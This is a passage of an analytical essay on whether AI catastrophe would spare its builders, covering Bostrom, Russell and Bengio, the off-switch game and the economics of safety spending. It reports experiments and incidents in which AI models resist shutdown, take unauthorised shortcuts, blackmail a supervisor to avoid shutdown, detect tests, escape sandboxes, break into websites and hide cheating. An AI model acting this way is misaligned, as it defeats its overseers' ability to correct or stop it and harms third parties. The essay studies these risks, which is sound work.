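These objections concern one state's lead over another. Bostrom's argument depends on a system having a lead over everybody, so not all of them apply to it. Theft, for example, may keep two governments level with each other. But if the model is uncontrollable, the thief has an uncontrollable system too, and humanity is no safer. Sabotage and slow manufacturing are more relevant, because a system without factories or data centres can't do much. Rendall and colleagues reply that it could spread copies of itself over the internet or persuade people to leave it running. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves count a takeover by misaligned AI as a credible risk.

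The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues answer that people speculating about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against confidence in the countermeasures, but if we can't work out what a superintelligence could do, we can't be sure that it would overcome them either.

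A catastrophe could also be global even if no one had a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a gradual process in which competition leads people to hand over more and more decisions to AI until they can't take them back. An uncontrolled system too weak to conquer anything might also release a pathogen that crossed every border. But governments could still respond to the pathogen, and some people might get a vaccine or isolate themselves in time. A decisive advantage therefore makes catastrophe more likely and also removes the means by which some people might have escaped it. Without that advantage, someone who claims that the harm would be non-excludable has to give another reason why protection would fail.

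### What experiments on current models show

Researchers have recently tested whether models resist shutdown, take more power than they need or hide what they are doing. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of AI agents at work and had seven models continue from there. It used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, with six wordings of the request and ten insertion points in each record, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on software repairs, 1.4% on recorded sessions with human developers and 3.6% on command-line tasks.

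The table gives the results for the command-line tasks. It also includes a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and tests in which the researchers hid unauthorised shutdown requests in files that the models read.

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check | Stopped for an unauthorised request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
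| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Some of this resistance looks like ordinary caution. Fable 5 often ignored requests it could not verify, but it was also very hard to fool. On the command-line tasks, it called the request suspicious in 38.6% of its non-compliant responses and put the task first in 22.0%. But caution can't explain all of the resistance, because in the sessions with human developers, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

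Two other experiments tested for a wider range of behaviour. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, had seven models administer a Linux computer through 2,800 tasks. They looked for self-preservation, unnecessary privileges, hoarding of resources, unauthorised changes and concealment, such as tampering with logs. A model might configure remote access as instructed but also add a key that would let it back in later. After correcting for errors by the AI judges, they estimated that rates of such behaviour ranged from 0 to about 5% across the models. When they prompted models to seek power, their method detected it every time.

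*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the model had to save a training run that was about to be terminated to cut costs, and could either ask for an extension or disable the cost controls. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these. Blocking the approved procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

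Other tests put a model's own survival at stake. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model makes the same decision twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the proposed replacement. The model shows a bias if its recommendation to keep or replace the current system changes with its role. The bias was greatest when the replacement was less than 2% better. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts a 2025 experiment in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

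These results support a weak form of instrumental convergence. Models sometimes protect themselves or exceed their authority without being told to, though rarely in realistic settings. The results give much less support to the claim that this behavior would lead to catastrophe. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) notes that researchers measure power-seeking by proxies such as altering the board to win at chess. Thorstad adds that resisting shutdown in a harmless task doesn't show that a model would resist when continuing would cause an existential catastrophe. A model that cares at all about people would have far more reason to stop in that case.

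Low rates also don't rule out a treacherous turn, because a system that was waiting until it was stronger would behave as well in tests as a well-meaning one. Tests can distinguish the two only if the models don't detect that they are being tested, and Rendall and colleagues report that frontier models can often detect this and sometimes adapt their behaviour. Azarm and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they had detected a test, but a model could do so without writing it down. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were much less likely to recognise a test based on real developers' conversations, which makes such tests more informative.

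None of these experiments measured global reach. They recorded what models did in sandboxes and replayed conversations, and a model's tendency to disable a cost control isn't evidence that it could overcome every government. The experiments also provide little evidence about whether models are indifferent to who owns them. Most of the shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* helped to complete the operator's task, which looks more like excessive zeal than indifference to the operator. Researchers could test for indifference more directly by running the same scenario twice, once with harm to the model's developer and once with harm to strangers.

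## Checking Russell's and Bengio's arguments about loss of control

Bostrom's argument depends on one system getting so far ahead that nobody can stop it. The argument of Stuart Russell, co-author of a widely used AI textbook, starts instead from how engineers tell machines what to do. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, worries about how many people may soon be able to build or release a dangerous system. Both warn of *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against people's interests and they can no longer correct it or shut it down.

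A developer could lose control of an AI system and still escape the harm it causes. Anyone who cites Russell or Bengio for the premise that the harm would spare nobody therefore has to check whether their arguments support both the loss of control and the further claim that the resulting harm would reach everyone, including the developer.

### Machines with fixed objectives

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell criticises the "standard model" of AI, in which people specify an objective and a machine finds the best way to achieve it. The model works for chess and Go, where the rules define winning. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues that in the real world people have almost no chance of stating everything they want without errors or omissions. A machine will sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out if that helps it succeed, and a more capable machine will find more drastic ways to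 do so.

Russell calls this the King Midas problem. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and even his food did. Russell writes in an OpenMind essay that getting what one asks for "is not always a good thing". Midas, who stated the objective, starves, but his neighbours can still eat. Another example, from *Human Compatible*, comes closer to a harm that spares nobody. People ask a machine to make the oceans less acidic, and it finds a chemical reaction that does so but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, which they and everyone else breathe.

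Russell's real-world example supports the premise less well. He argues that social-media algorithms, whose objective is to maximise clicks, learn to manipulate people's preferences, with disastrous results for democracies. If he is right, a badly chosen objective has hurt many people but made a lot of money for the companies that chose it. A wrong objective harms whoever chose it only if the machine damages something they need and can't replace.

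Russell also compares humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose ancestors accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans. In a passage quoted in the Cato Institute's review of the book, he writes that gorillas now have "essentially no future" beyond what humans allow. Producing a more intelligent species gave them no control over it. The comparison has limits, since gorillas never designed or tested a human. A whole species can also depend on another's goodwill without every member suffering, as some gorillas live in well-guarded reserves while others have lost their forests.

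The developers of today's language models rarely write down a single objective of the kind Russell had in mind. They train a model on text, human judgements and practice tasks, and any goals it has result from that training. Bengio co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the United Nations set up to assess AI. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warns that current training methods can lead AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) to adopt goals of their own. Russell's argument depends on the machine pursuing the wrong goal and resisting correction, whether or not people chose that goal, and a builder who doesn't know what the goal is will find it harder to correct.

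### The off-switch game

Many AI researchers reply that people could just switch the machine off. Russell answers in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that a superintelligent machine would have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it. Even without an instinct for survival, the machine would have a reason to do so, because it will fail at almost any objective if it is off. This incentive is an example of the instrumental convergence that Bostrom describes.

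*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, shows when a machine would leave its off switch alone. In the game, a person can press the switch, but the machine moves first. It can act without asking, propose the action and wait for an answer, or switch itself off.

Suppose a gardening robot is deciding whether to cut down its owner's tree. It aims only to do what is best for her, but it isn't sure what that is. It thinks there is an 80% chance that she would welcome losing the tree, which would have a value of 10 to her, and a 20% chance that she would regret it, which would have a value of −20. She knows which is true, and will switch the robot off only if she would regret losing the tree.

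| | She would welcome it (80%) | She would regret it (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fell the tree without asking** | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| **Propose it and wait** | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| **Switch itself off** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch usable, because the owner will stop it exactly when it is about to make a mistake. In general, if *U* is the value of the action to an owner who never errs, the gain from waiting is

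E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E is the average over everything the robot considers possible. This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action might be good and might be bad.

Suppose instead that the robot has a fixed objective that values felling the tree at 10, whatever the owner thinks. She behaves as before, and the robot expects her to press the switch 20% of the time. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and felling at once is worth 10, so the robot gains 2 by disabling the switch. It would be indifferent only if it were sure that she would never press the switch. Unlike the uncertain robot, it doesn't treat a press as evidence that felling the tree would be wrong, only as an obstacle to its objective.

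Uncertainty alone would not give a robot a reason to wait. If lightning triggered the switch 20% of the time, regardless of what the owner wanted, the uncertain robot would get 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 by waiting and 4 by acting. It has a reason to wait only because the owner's decision is evidence of what she wants.

People also make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong decision a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*, which is better than 4 only if *e* is below one third. If the robot has watched her for years and is now 99% sure she would welcome the felling, it will wait only if she errs less than about 2% of the time. As a machine becomes more confident about what people want, people have to be more reliable for it to keep deferring to them.

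Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in a more realistic model, in which people err less often when more is at stake. They argue, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the toddler an off switch. An adult might look much like that toddler to a superintelligent machine.

### The proposed cure and its critics

Russell wants developers to build machines that are uncertain about human preferences. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he restates three principles from his book: a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out unsure what they are, and it should learn about them from what people do.

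The main criticism is that the game assumes the person at the switch knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-authored, drops that assumption. In its example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code is legacy (for 1.0) or modern (for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely. Stopping the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs.

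| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, a user with version 1.0 expects to lose 1 on average and stops it, while a user with version 2.0 expects to gain 2 and lets it run. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code, the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. A perfectly helpful assistant can therefore do better by sometimes bypassing a perfectly rational user.

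The bypass is good for the user on average. It is still a safety problem, because someone who sees a machine ignore its off switch can't easily tell whether it knows something useful or has the wrong goal. The problem disappears if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed. However, Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user more information, or allowing limited communication, sometimes makes the assistant defer less. A system far more capable than people would presumably know a lot that it couldn't explain to them.

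Critics have also questioned the assumptions that the machine and the person want exactly the same thing, that the machine loses nothing by asking, and that the game is played only once. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original model's assumptions about beliefs and human error typically unrealistic, and solves the game without them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves noted that a machine with another source of information about people's preferences might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

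A later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), treats uncertainty as only one of three requirements for safety. The second is incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked. The third is non-Archimedean utilities, under which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another.

These criticisms concern the proposed solution, not the argument that builders could lose control of their machines. If the solution doesn't work, we have more reason to fear that they will lose control.

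### What this means for the builder

The off-switch calculations don't depend on who built the machine. A robot that gains by disabling its switch gains just as much whether the person reaching for it is the company's founder, a regulator or a foreign soldier. The builder starts with advantages, such as the passwords, the code and the keys to the data centre. But these are all ways of interfering with the machine, so a machine with the wrong objective has reason to remove them first.

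This supports the claim that building the system gives no lasting privileged control over it, but only for machines that are able to defeat their builders, since a machine could have a reason to disable its off switch without being able to. Russell assumes the machine is able to because he assumes it is superintelligent.

How exposed the builder is also depends on how far the damage spreads, as in Bostrom's argument. Russell expects machines to pursue wrong objectives "on a global scale with superhuman capabilities", and so to damage things that the builder shares with everybody else.

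The proposed solution could also change who is at risk. The gardening robot defers to its owner, but the neighbour who enjoys the tree's shade can't switch it off. Russell's first principle refers to human preferences in general, but he lists how a machine should weigh different people's interests as an unsolved problem. If developers learned to make a machine defer reliably to one government and nobody else, that government might stay safe while other people suffered.

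### One uncontrolled system may be enough

A safe design protects the world only if everyone uses it. Russell is pessimistic about enforcement. He imagines a villain who removes the safety features from an AI system to take over the world and ends up destroying it instead. He calls this a hugely magnified version of the problem of malicious software, which nobody has solved.

Bengio's 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise* describes several ways an autonomous system could come to do catastrophic harm. For instance, someone might deliberately give it a destructive goal, or it might adopt dangerous means to a goal that looked harmless. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), Bengio and 24 co-authors, including Russell, warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems. Such systems might copy themselves across servers around the world, and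 the outcome could be human extinction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also counts both accidents and deliberate releases as routes to loss of control.

If one failure is enough to cause a global catastrophe, the total risk depends heavily on the number of developers. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of releasing a system that causes such a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. A developer that eliminated its own 1% would still face about 8.6% from the other nine. So would a company that had left the industry, or a country that had never had an AI company.

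Bengio's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that defenders could not contain a single uncontrolled system. If other developers' systems could find and stop one that had escaped, a catastrophe might require two failures at once. In the example, the risk would then fall from 9.6% to about 0.4%. That figure is probably too optimistic, since developers use similar methods and may well fail in similar ways at about the same time.

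The phrase "uncontrolled or malicious" is too broad, because malicious use supports the premise that nobody is spared only if the system released is also uncontrolled. Russell's villain releases a system that he can't control, so he dies too. A more competent villain might use an obedient system to design a virus, then vaccinate himself and his friends before releasing it. The attack could be just as deadly for everyone else, but he would escape the harm.

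Bengio's remedy differs from Russell's. In 2025 he and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals in the world. He also founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build trustworthy AI and has CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In the same interview, he called for treaties and for guardrails like those on nuclear arms. If one uncontrolled system is enough to cause a catastrophe, he needs the treaties even if LawZero succeeds, because other developers could still build dangerous systems.

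People could also lose control by gradually handing decisions over to AI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe. Russell fears that people would become increasingly enfeebled in a civilisation run by machines. A community that lived apart and kept doing its own farming, teaching and governing without the machines might stay capable when others had not, at least if the machines, or the people still directing them, left it alone.

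### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

Bengio chairs an international assessment of AI risks that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), came out in February. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser.

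They define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". In February they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose this risk but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. They also reported that models had begun to distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations more often, which might let dangerous capabilities go undetected. Bengio told Transformer that several such concerns "were only theoretical until this year" (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

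"Anyone" includes the builder, so a system that still obeys its builder is not out of control in this sense. But the definition doesn't imply that the builder is harmed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which adopts the report's definition, notes that even an irreversible loss of control need not lead to extinction or catastrophe. The possible results range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity. Everyone would have lost power in such a world, but some people, perhaps including some of the system's builders, might still live comfortably.

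In the January 2025 edition, the experts recorded that some of them considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought its severity justified attention. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) traced much of the disagreement about AI risks to different expectations about how fast AI will improve, what society will do to limit the risks and how well those measures will work.

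All three bear on how likely a catastrophe is, not on whether the builder would escape one, so this disagreement leaves the premise untouched.

### The agents that got out in 2026

According to The News International's *UN experts say AI safety is ‘unravelling’* (2026), two OpenAI systems left their confined test environment five months after the February report. They reached the open internet and, with no human directing them, broke into several websites, including that of the AI platform Hugging Face. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said that agents from leading companies had escaped to cheat on their assigned tasks and had changed their answers to hide it. Wright (2026), in *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*, adds that the agents organised themselves into hierarchies.

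The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had not built them. This is evidence that harm from AI agents can reach organisations that did not develop them, which the laboratory experiments on shutdown and power-seeking could not provide. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that a local failure could spread across organisational and national boundaries, and that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

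But the incident provides very little evidence about whether an escaped agent would also harm its builder. The agents broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI may have lost people's trust or faced legal trouble, but that is a different harm from the one its agents did to others. On this evidence alone, an escaped agent mostly harms people other than its builder, as a factory's pollution mostly harms people downstream.

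Experts also disagree about what went wrong. The panel's default interpretation was that someone had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its more serious concern was that training had produced agents that knowingly violated safety instructions and concealed this. Better security would do much to solve the first problem but might not solve the second, because a more capable agent could study the new safeguards and plan around them.

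In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) called the year's incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. Whether the events of July were themselves a loss of control depends on the definition. The panel's broad definition requires only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires that there be no clear way to regain control, so the July events don't meet it, because people halted the agents.

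The damage was also far from existential. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic, a level below existential, when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population. Break-ins at several websites are many orders of magnitude smaller than that.

A purely digital attack would also need some way to do enormous physical harm. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, distinguishes three levels that people may have in mind when they imagine AI that improves itself:

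- It hacks computers and proves theorems far better than today's systems, but affects the physical world only through connections that already exist.
- It runs factories and robots on its own, and people can still follow its reasoning.
- It acts on ideas that people cannot understand at all.

The July agents got no further than a weak version of the first level. An AI at that level might still do terrible damage through power grids or automated laboratories, but breaking into a website doesn't show that it could kill everyone.

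The panel neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated the uncertainty as a reason to expect that people would stay in control. Researchers already track warning signs that would be stronger evidence of existential reach, such as systems that copy themselves without help or resist shutdown. A system that kept running on other people's computers after its developer and several governments had tried to remove it would be much more alarming than the July agents.

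### The three arguments side by side

| | Bostrom | Russell | Bengio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What goes wrong** | A superintelligent system pursues a goal that gives no weight to people | A machine pursues an objective that leaves out something people need | Someone loses control of an autonomous system or releases one deliberately |
| **Why the builder is not spared** | The system makes no exception for its owner, who may also be a threat to it | The machine has reason to disable every off switch, including the builder's | The builder cannot recall the system, and its own care does not prevent failures elsewhere |
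| **Why distance does not help** | The system uses up resources everywhere | The machine acts globally and damages things that everyone shares | The system can copy itself across networks, and its effects cross borders |
| **What the argument assumes** | One system gains a decisive strategic advantage | The objective stays wrong, and the machine can defeat attempts to correct it | One failure is enough, because defenders cannot contain it |

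These three arguments are not independent evidence. Russell cites Bostrom's book, and Russell and Bengio co-wrote the 2024 *Science* paper. More importantly, all three arguments depend on the assumption that nobody would stop the system in time. If governments, companies or other AI systems could reliably contain an escaped system, none of the three would show that the harm would affect everyone.

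The other assumptions differ, so an objection to one argument may not apply to the others. Someone who doubts that a single system could suddenly outstrip the rest of the world would object to Bostrom's argument, but could still accept Bengio's worry about many developers and weak defences. Russell's fixed objectives may not describe today's language models well, but Bostrom's argument applies to a harmful goal wherever it comes from.

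The arguments also support different parts of the premise. Russell gives the clearest reason to think the builder would lose control along with everyone else, and Bengio explains why staying out of the race would not protect anyone. To support the claim that the harm would then reach everyone on Earth, both rely on something like Bostrom's picture of a system powerful enough to use up or destroy what people need to live.

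## Estimating how far safety would be undersupplied

If nobody would escape an AI catastrophe, every actor has a selfish reason to pay for some safety, but each spends too little because it can free-ride on the others. A simple model shows how large the shortfall could be and what it depends on.

### How much actors would spend by choice

Let *p*₀ be the probability of catastrophe if nobody spends anything on safety, and let *S* be the total that all actors spend. Spending lowers the probability to

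*p* = *p*₀ × exp(−*S*/*k*),

where *k* stands for how expensive safety is. Every additional 0.69*k* of spending halves the remaining risk. There are *N* equal actors, and each would lose *L* in a catastrophe.

One more dollar of spending lowers an actor's own expected loss by *pL*/*k* dollars. The actor keeps spending while this is more than a dollar and stops when the risk has fallen to *k*/*L*. Voluntary spending therefore reaches

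*S* = *k* ln(*p*₀*L*/*k*).

The same dollar also protects the other actors, so it is worth *N* times as much to the group. The group does best if spending continues until the risk is *k*/(*NL*), which takes

*S* = *k* ln(*p*₀*NL*/*k*).

Voluntary spending falls short by *k* ln *N* and leaves the risk *N* times too high.

Suppose *p*₀ is 10%, *L* is $50 trillion, *N* is 4 and *k* is $100 billion. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true values.

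| | Voluntary | Best for all four |
|---|---|---|
| **Total spending** | $391 billion | $530 billion |
| **Remaining risk** | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| **Expected loss of all four** | $400 billion | $100 billion |
| **Spending plus expected loss** | $791 billion | $630 billion |

Free-riding costs the four actors a total of $161 billion. But they still remove 98% of the original risk without any agreement, so a good can be undersupplied even when actors provide a lot of it.

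The result depends heavily on *k*. If safety were ten times as expensive, voluntary spending would leave a risk of 2%, compared with the 0.5% that would be best for the group. If *k* were $6 trillion, it would exceed each actor's expected loss of $5 trillion, and nobody would spend anything. The risk would stay at 10%, although the group would do best to spend $7.2 trillion and cut it to 3%. The worst failures occur when safety is too expensive for any one actor but still worth buying for the group.

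Adding a fifth equal actor would raise the best level of spending to $552 billion but leave voluntary spending at $391 billion. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* proves more generally that the voluntary total stays constant as the number of identical actors grows. In practice, another developer might also raise *p*₀ by building another system that could fail.

Outside money may not help much either. If a philanthropist spent $100 billion on safety in the four-actor example, the actors would cut their own spending by $100 billion, and the risk would still be 0.2%. To reduce the risk further, the philanthropist would have to spend more than $391 billion or pay for something the actors would not have bought themselves.

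### When one actor pays for everything

Now suppose the four actors would lose $80 trillion, $60 trillion, $40 trillion and $20 trillion. The total loss is still $200 trillion, so the best level of spending hasn't changed. But the actor with the most to lose would spend until total spending reached $438 billion, whereas the others would stop at $409 billion, $369 billion and $300 billion. Once the first actor has spent $438 billion, the others have no reason to add anything, so it pays for everything.

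The remaining risk is 0.125%, or 2.5 times the best level. In general, this multiple equals the total loss divided by the largest actor's loss. More unequal losses therefore reduce the shortfall in safety, though they also make the burden less fair.

Olson called a group *privileged* if at least one member gains enough from a collective good to pay for it alone. He expected such a group to get some of the good, though not necessarily the best amount. Both sets of four actors are privileged groups. Large groups, which he called *latent*, are at the other extreme.

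How much is spent on reducing the same danger depends on whether people act separately or through governments. If a person values his life at $10 million, a 10% risk of catastrophe costs him $1 million in expectation. That is far below a *k* of $100 billion, so eight billion people acting separately would spend nothing. If governments act for them, a few actors have enormous stakes. The lives of 330 million Americans, valued at $10 million each, come to $3,300 trillion, and a government that counted all of this would spend about $810 billion in the example.

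A company has much less at stake if it counts only money. In the example, an actor spends nothing unless it would lose more than $1 trillion, and shareholders can't lose more than their company is worth. Its executives would die too, but they may not count their own lives when they set the safety budget. So the prediction depends on whether the actors are states protecting their citizens or companies protecting their shareholders.

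Even a privileged group can end up with less safety if its largest member can commit to spending nothing. Varian analyses a version of the model in which one actor moves first. If the $80 trillion actor credibly refused to pay, the $60 trillion actor would spend $409 billion. The risk would be slightly higher, at 0.167%, but the largest actor would save the $438 billion it would otherwise have spent. It would prefer to pay only if its stake were more than about five times the next largest. Varian proves that when reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, letting one actor move first never makes the system more reliable and can make it less so.

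### How efforts combine

The estimate so far assumes that a dollar of safety spending has the same effect whoever spends it. This may be roughly true of searching for flaws in a widely used model, since each tester can find some that the others missed. For other tasks, the outcome depends more on the least careful or most successful actor than on total spending.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared the usual case, where contributions add up, with two others. Under the *weakest-link* rule, everyone gets the smallest amount anyone provides, as when each person maintains one link of a chain. Under the *best-shot* rule, everyone gets the largest amount anyone provides, as when many people pursue a single prize and one success is enough. Hirshleifer found that the weakest-link rule reduces undersupply and the best-shot rule worsens it.

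The weakest-link rule helps because an actor that spends less makes everyone less safe, including itself, and the others can't make up the difference. Suppose each of the four equal actors builds its own system, and the risk depends on whichever spends least. Each would spend $391 billion if the others did, which is also the best amount for the group. But if one spends nothing, the others have no reason to spend anything, so each needs to trust the others to spend, as Hume's neighbours had to trust each other when they drained their meadow.

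When stakes are unequal under the weakest-link rule, the actor with the least to lose determines the level of safety for everyone. The actor with $20 trillion at stake stops spending at $300 billion, the others gain nothing by spending more, and the risk stays at 0.5% when the best level would be 0.2%. A larger group is also more likely to include someone who cares little about safety or finds it unusually expensive. Varian concludes that adding actors with different costs tends to make a system more reliable if reliability depends on total effort, but less reliable if it depends on the lowest effort.

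Varian's results for best shot are less pessimistic than Hirshleifer's. In Varian's model, one actor makes all the effort even when efforts add up, so best shot is no worse than adding efforts together. Laboratory evidence strongly supports Hirshleifer's ranking, in which free-riding is lowest under weakest link and highest under best shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested it in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* by having people contribute one after another under each rule.

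The economist Scott Barrett sorted global public goods similarly in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), adding goods that depend on restraint or a common standard. The table pairs his types with tasks in AI safety.

| Type | Supply depends on | Barrett's example | AI safety task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single best effort** | The most successful attempt | Deflecting an asteroid | Discovering how to control a very capable system |
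| **Weakest link** | The least effort anyone makes | Eradicating a disease | Getting every developer to use that method and prevent theft of its models |
| **Aggregate effort** | Everyone's total | Limiting climate change | Searching for flaws in shared models |
| **Mutual restraint** | What everyone refrains from doing | Not using nuclear weapons | Not racing to build unsafe systems |
| **Coordination** | Everyone doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | Agreeing on a format for incident reports |

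In *Friendly AI as a global public good*, Wulfsohn (2016) applied Barrett's types of public good to superintelligence, assuming governments would lead its development. He classed the technical problem of making it safe as single best effort. Since one country might find the problem worth solving alone, he expected a substantial attempt as long as there was no race. He classed two other tasks as mutual restraint: not racing, and not seizing the benefits of superintelligence for one country or faction. He thought these would be harder because each government would be tempted and would expect its rivals to be tempted too. He suggested the taboo on using nuclear weapons as a model for this restraint.

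Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem, because once one country has done it, nobody else has to do anything. Discovering a method of controlling AI is also a best-shot problem, but if one uncontrolled system is enough to cause a catastrophe, as Bengio fears, getting developers to adopt the method is a weakest-link problem. Publishing the method doesn't solve that problem unless the method burdens developers so little that they all adopt it willingly.

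Even for discovery, a country that can pay may choose not to. In a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) notes that leaders would rather have another country pay if it can afford to. He also shows that goods of the same type can have very different outcomes. Protecting the ozone layer and limiting climate change both depend on aggregate effort, but only the ozone treaty had succeeded. Barrett credited its trade sanctions against countries that stayed out. Anomaly adds that replacing fossil fuels cost much more than replacing the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which had cheap substitutes. In the spending model, this difference in cost is a difference in *k*.

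Mutual restraint doesn't fit the spending model well, because it mainly requires actors to give up what they would gain by going ahead. Barrett thought that goods of this kind need no financing but are hard to enforce. So a large safety budget can't make up for a race if the race is the main source of danger.

### Jones's estimate of the best level

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a similar model with American data. In it, one person represents the whole population and decides how much income to give up over the next decade to reduce a single risk of extinction at the end of it. Spending reduces the risk along the same kind of curve as above, but cannot eliminate it.

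| Input | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk without any spending** | 1% | 0–2% |
| **Share of the risk that spending can remove** | 50% | 0–100% |
| **Share of that removable risk eliminated by a full year's GDP** | 50% | 0–99% |
| **Value of a life** | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| **Years until the danger** | 10 | 5–20 |

The value of a life is close to what American agencies use to assess safety rules. Someone who values his life at $10 million would pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000), to avoid a 1% risk of death. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

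With these inputs, Jones calculates that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

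These percentages seem too high for the inputs. In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. Yet spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. The problem appears to be mismatched units, because the equation compares a decade's spending with the value of a single year's consumption. If both cover the whole decade, the baseline inputs justify no spending at all. Jones finds that a 0.5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP, but with this correction, the same spending would require a 5% risk.

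A 5% risk is not an extreme assumption, since Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. But after the correction, his figures don't show that a 1% risk would justify such large sums.

His broader conclusion, that "even a selfish perspective suggests we are underinvesting", has better support. In slides from August 2025, Jones says it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion. If 330 million American lives are worth $10 million each, that spending is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by at least 0.003 percentage points. Jones's baseline curve implies a reduction of only about 0.001 points. But on that curve, the first $100 billion is hardly more effective than the trillions that follow, whereas a sensible government would fund the most promising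 measures first.

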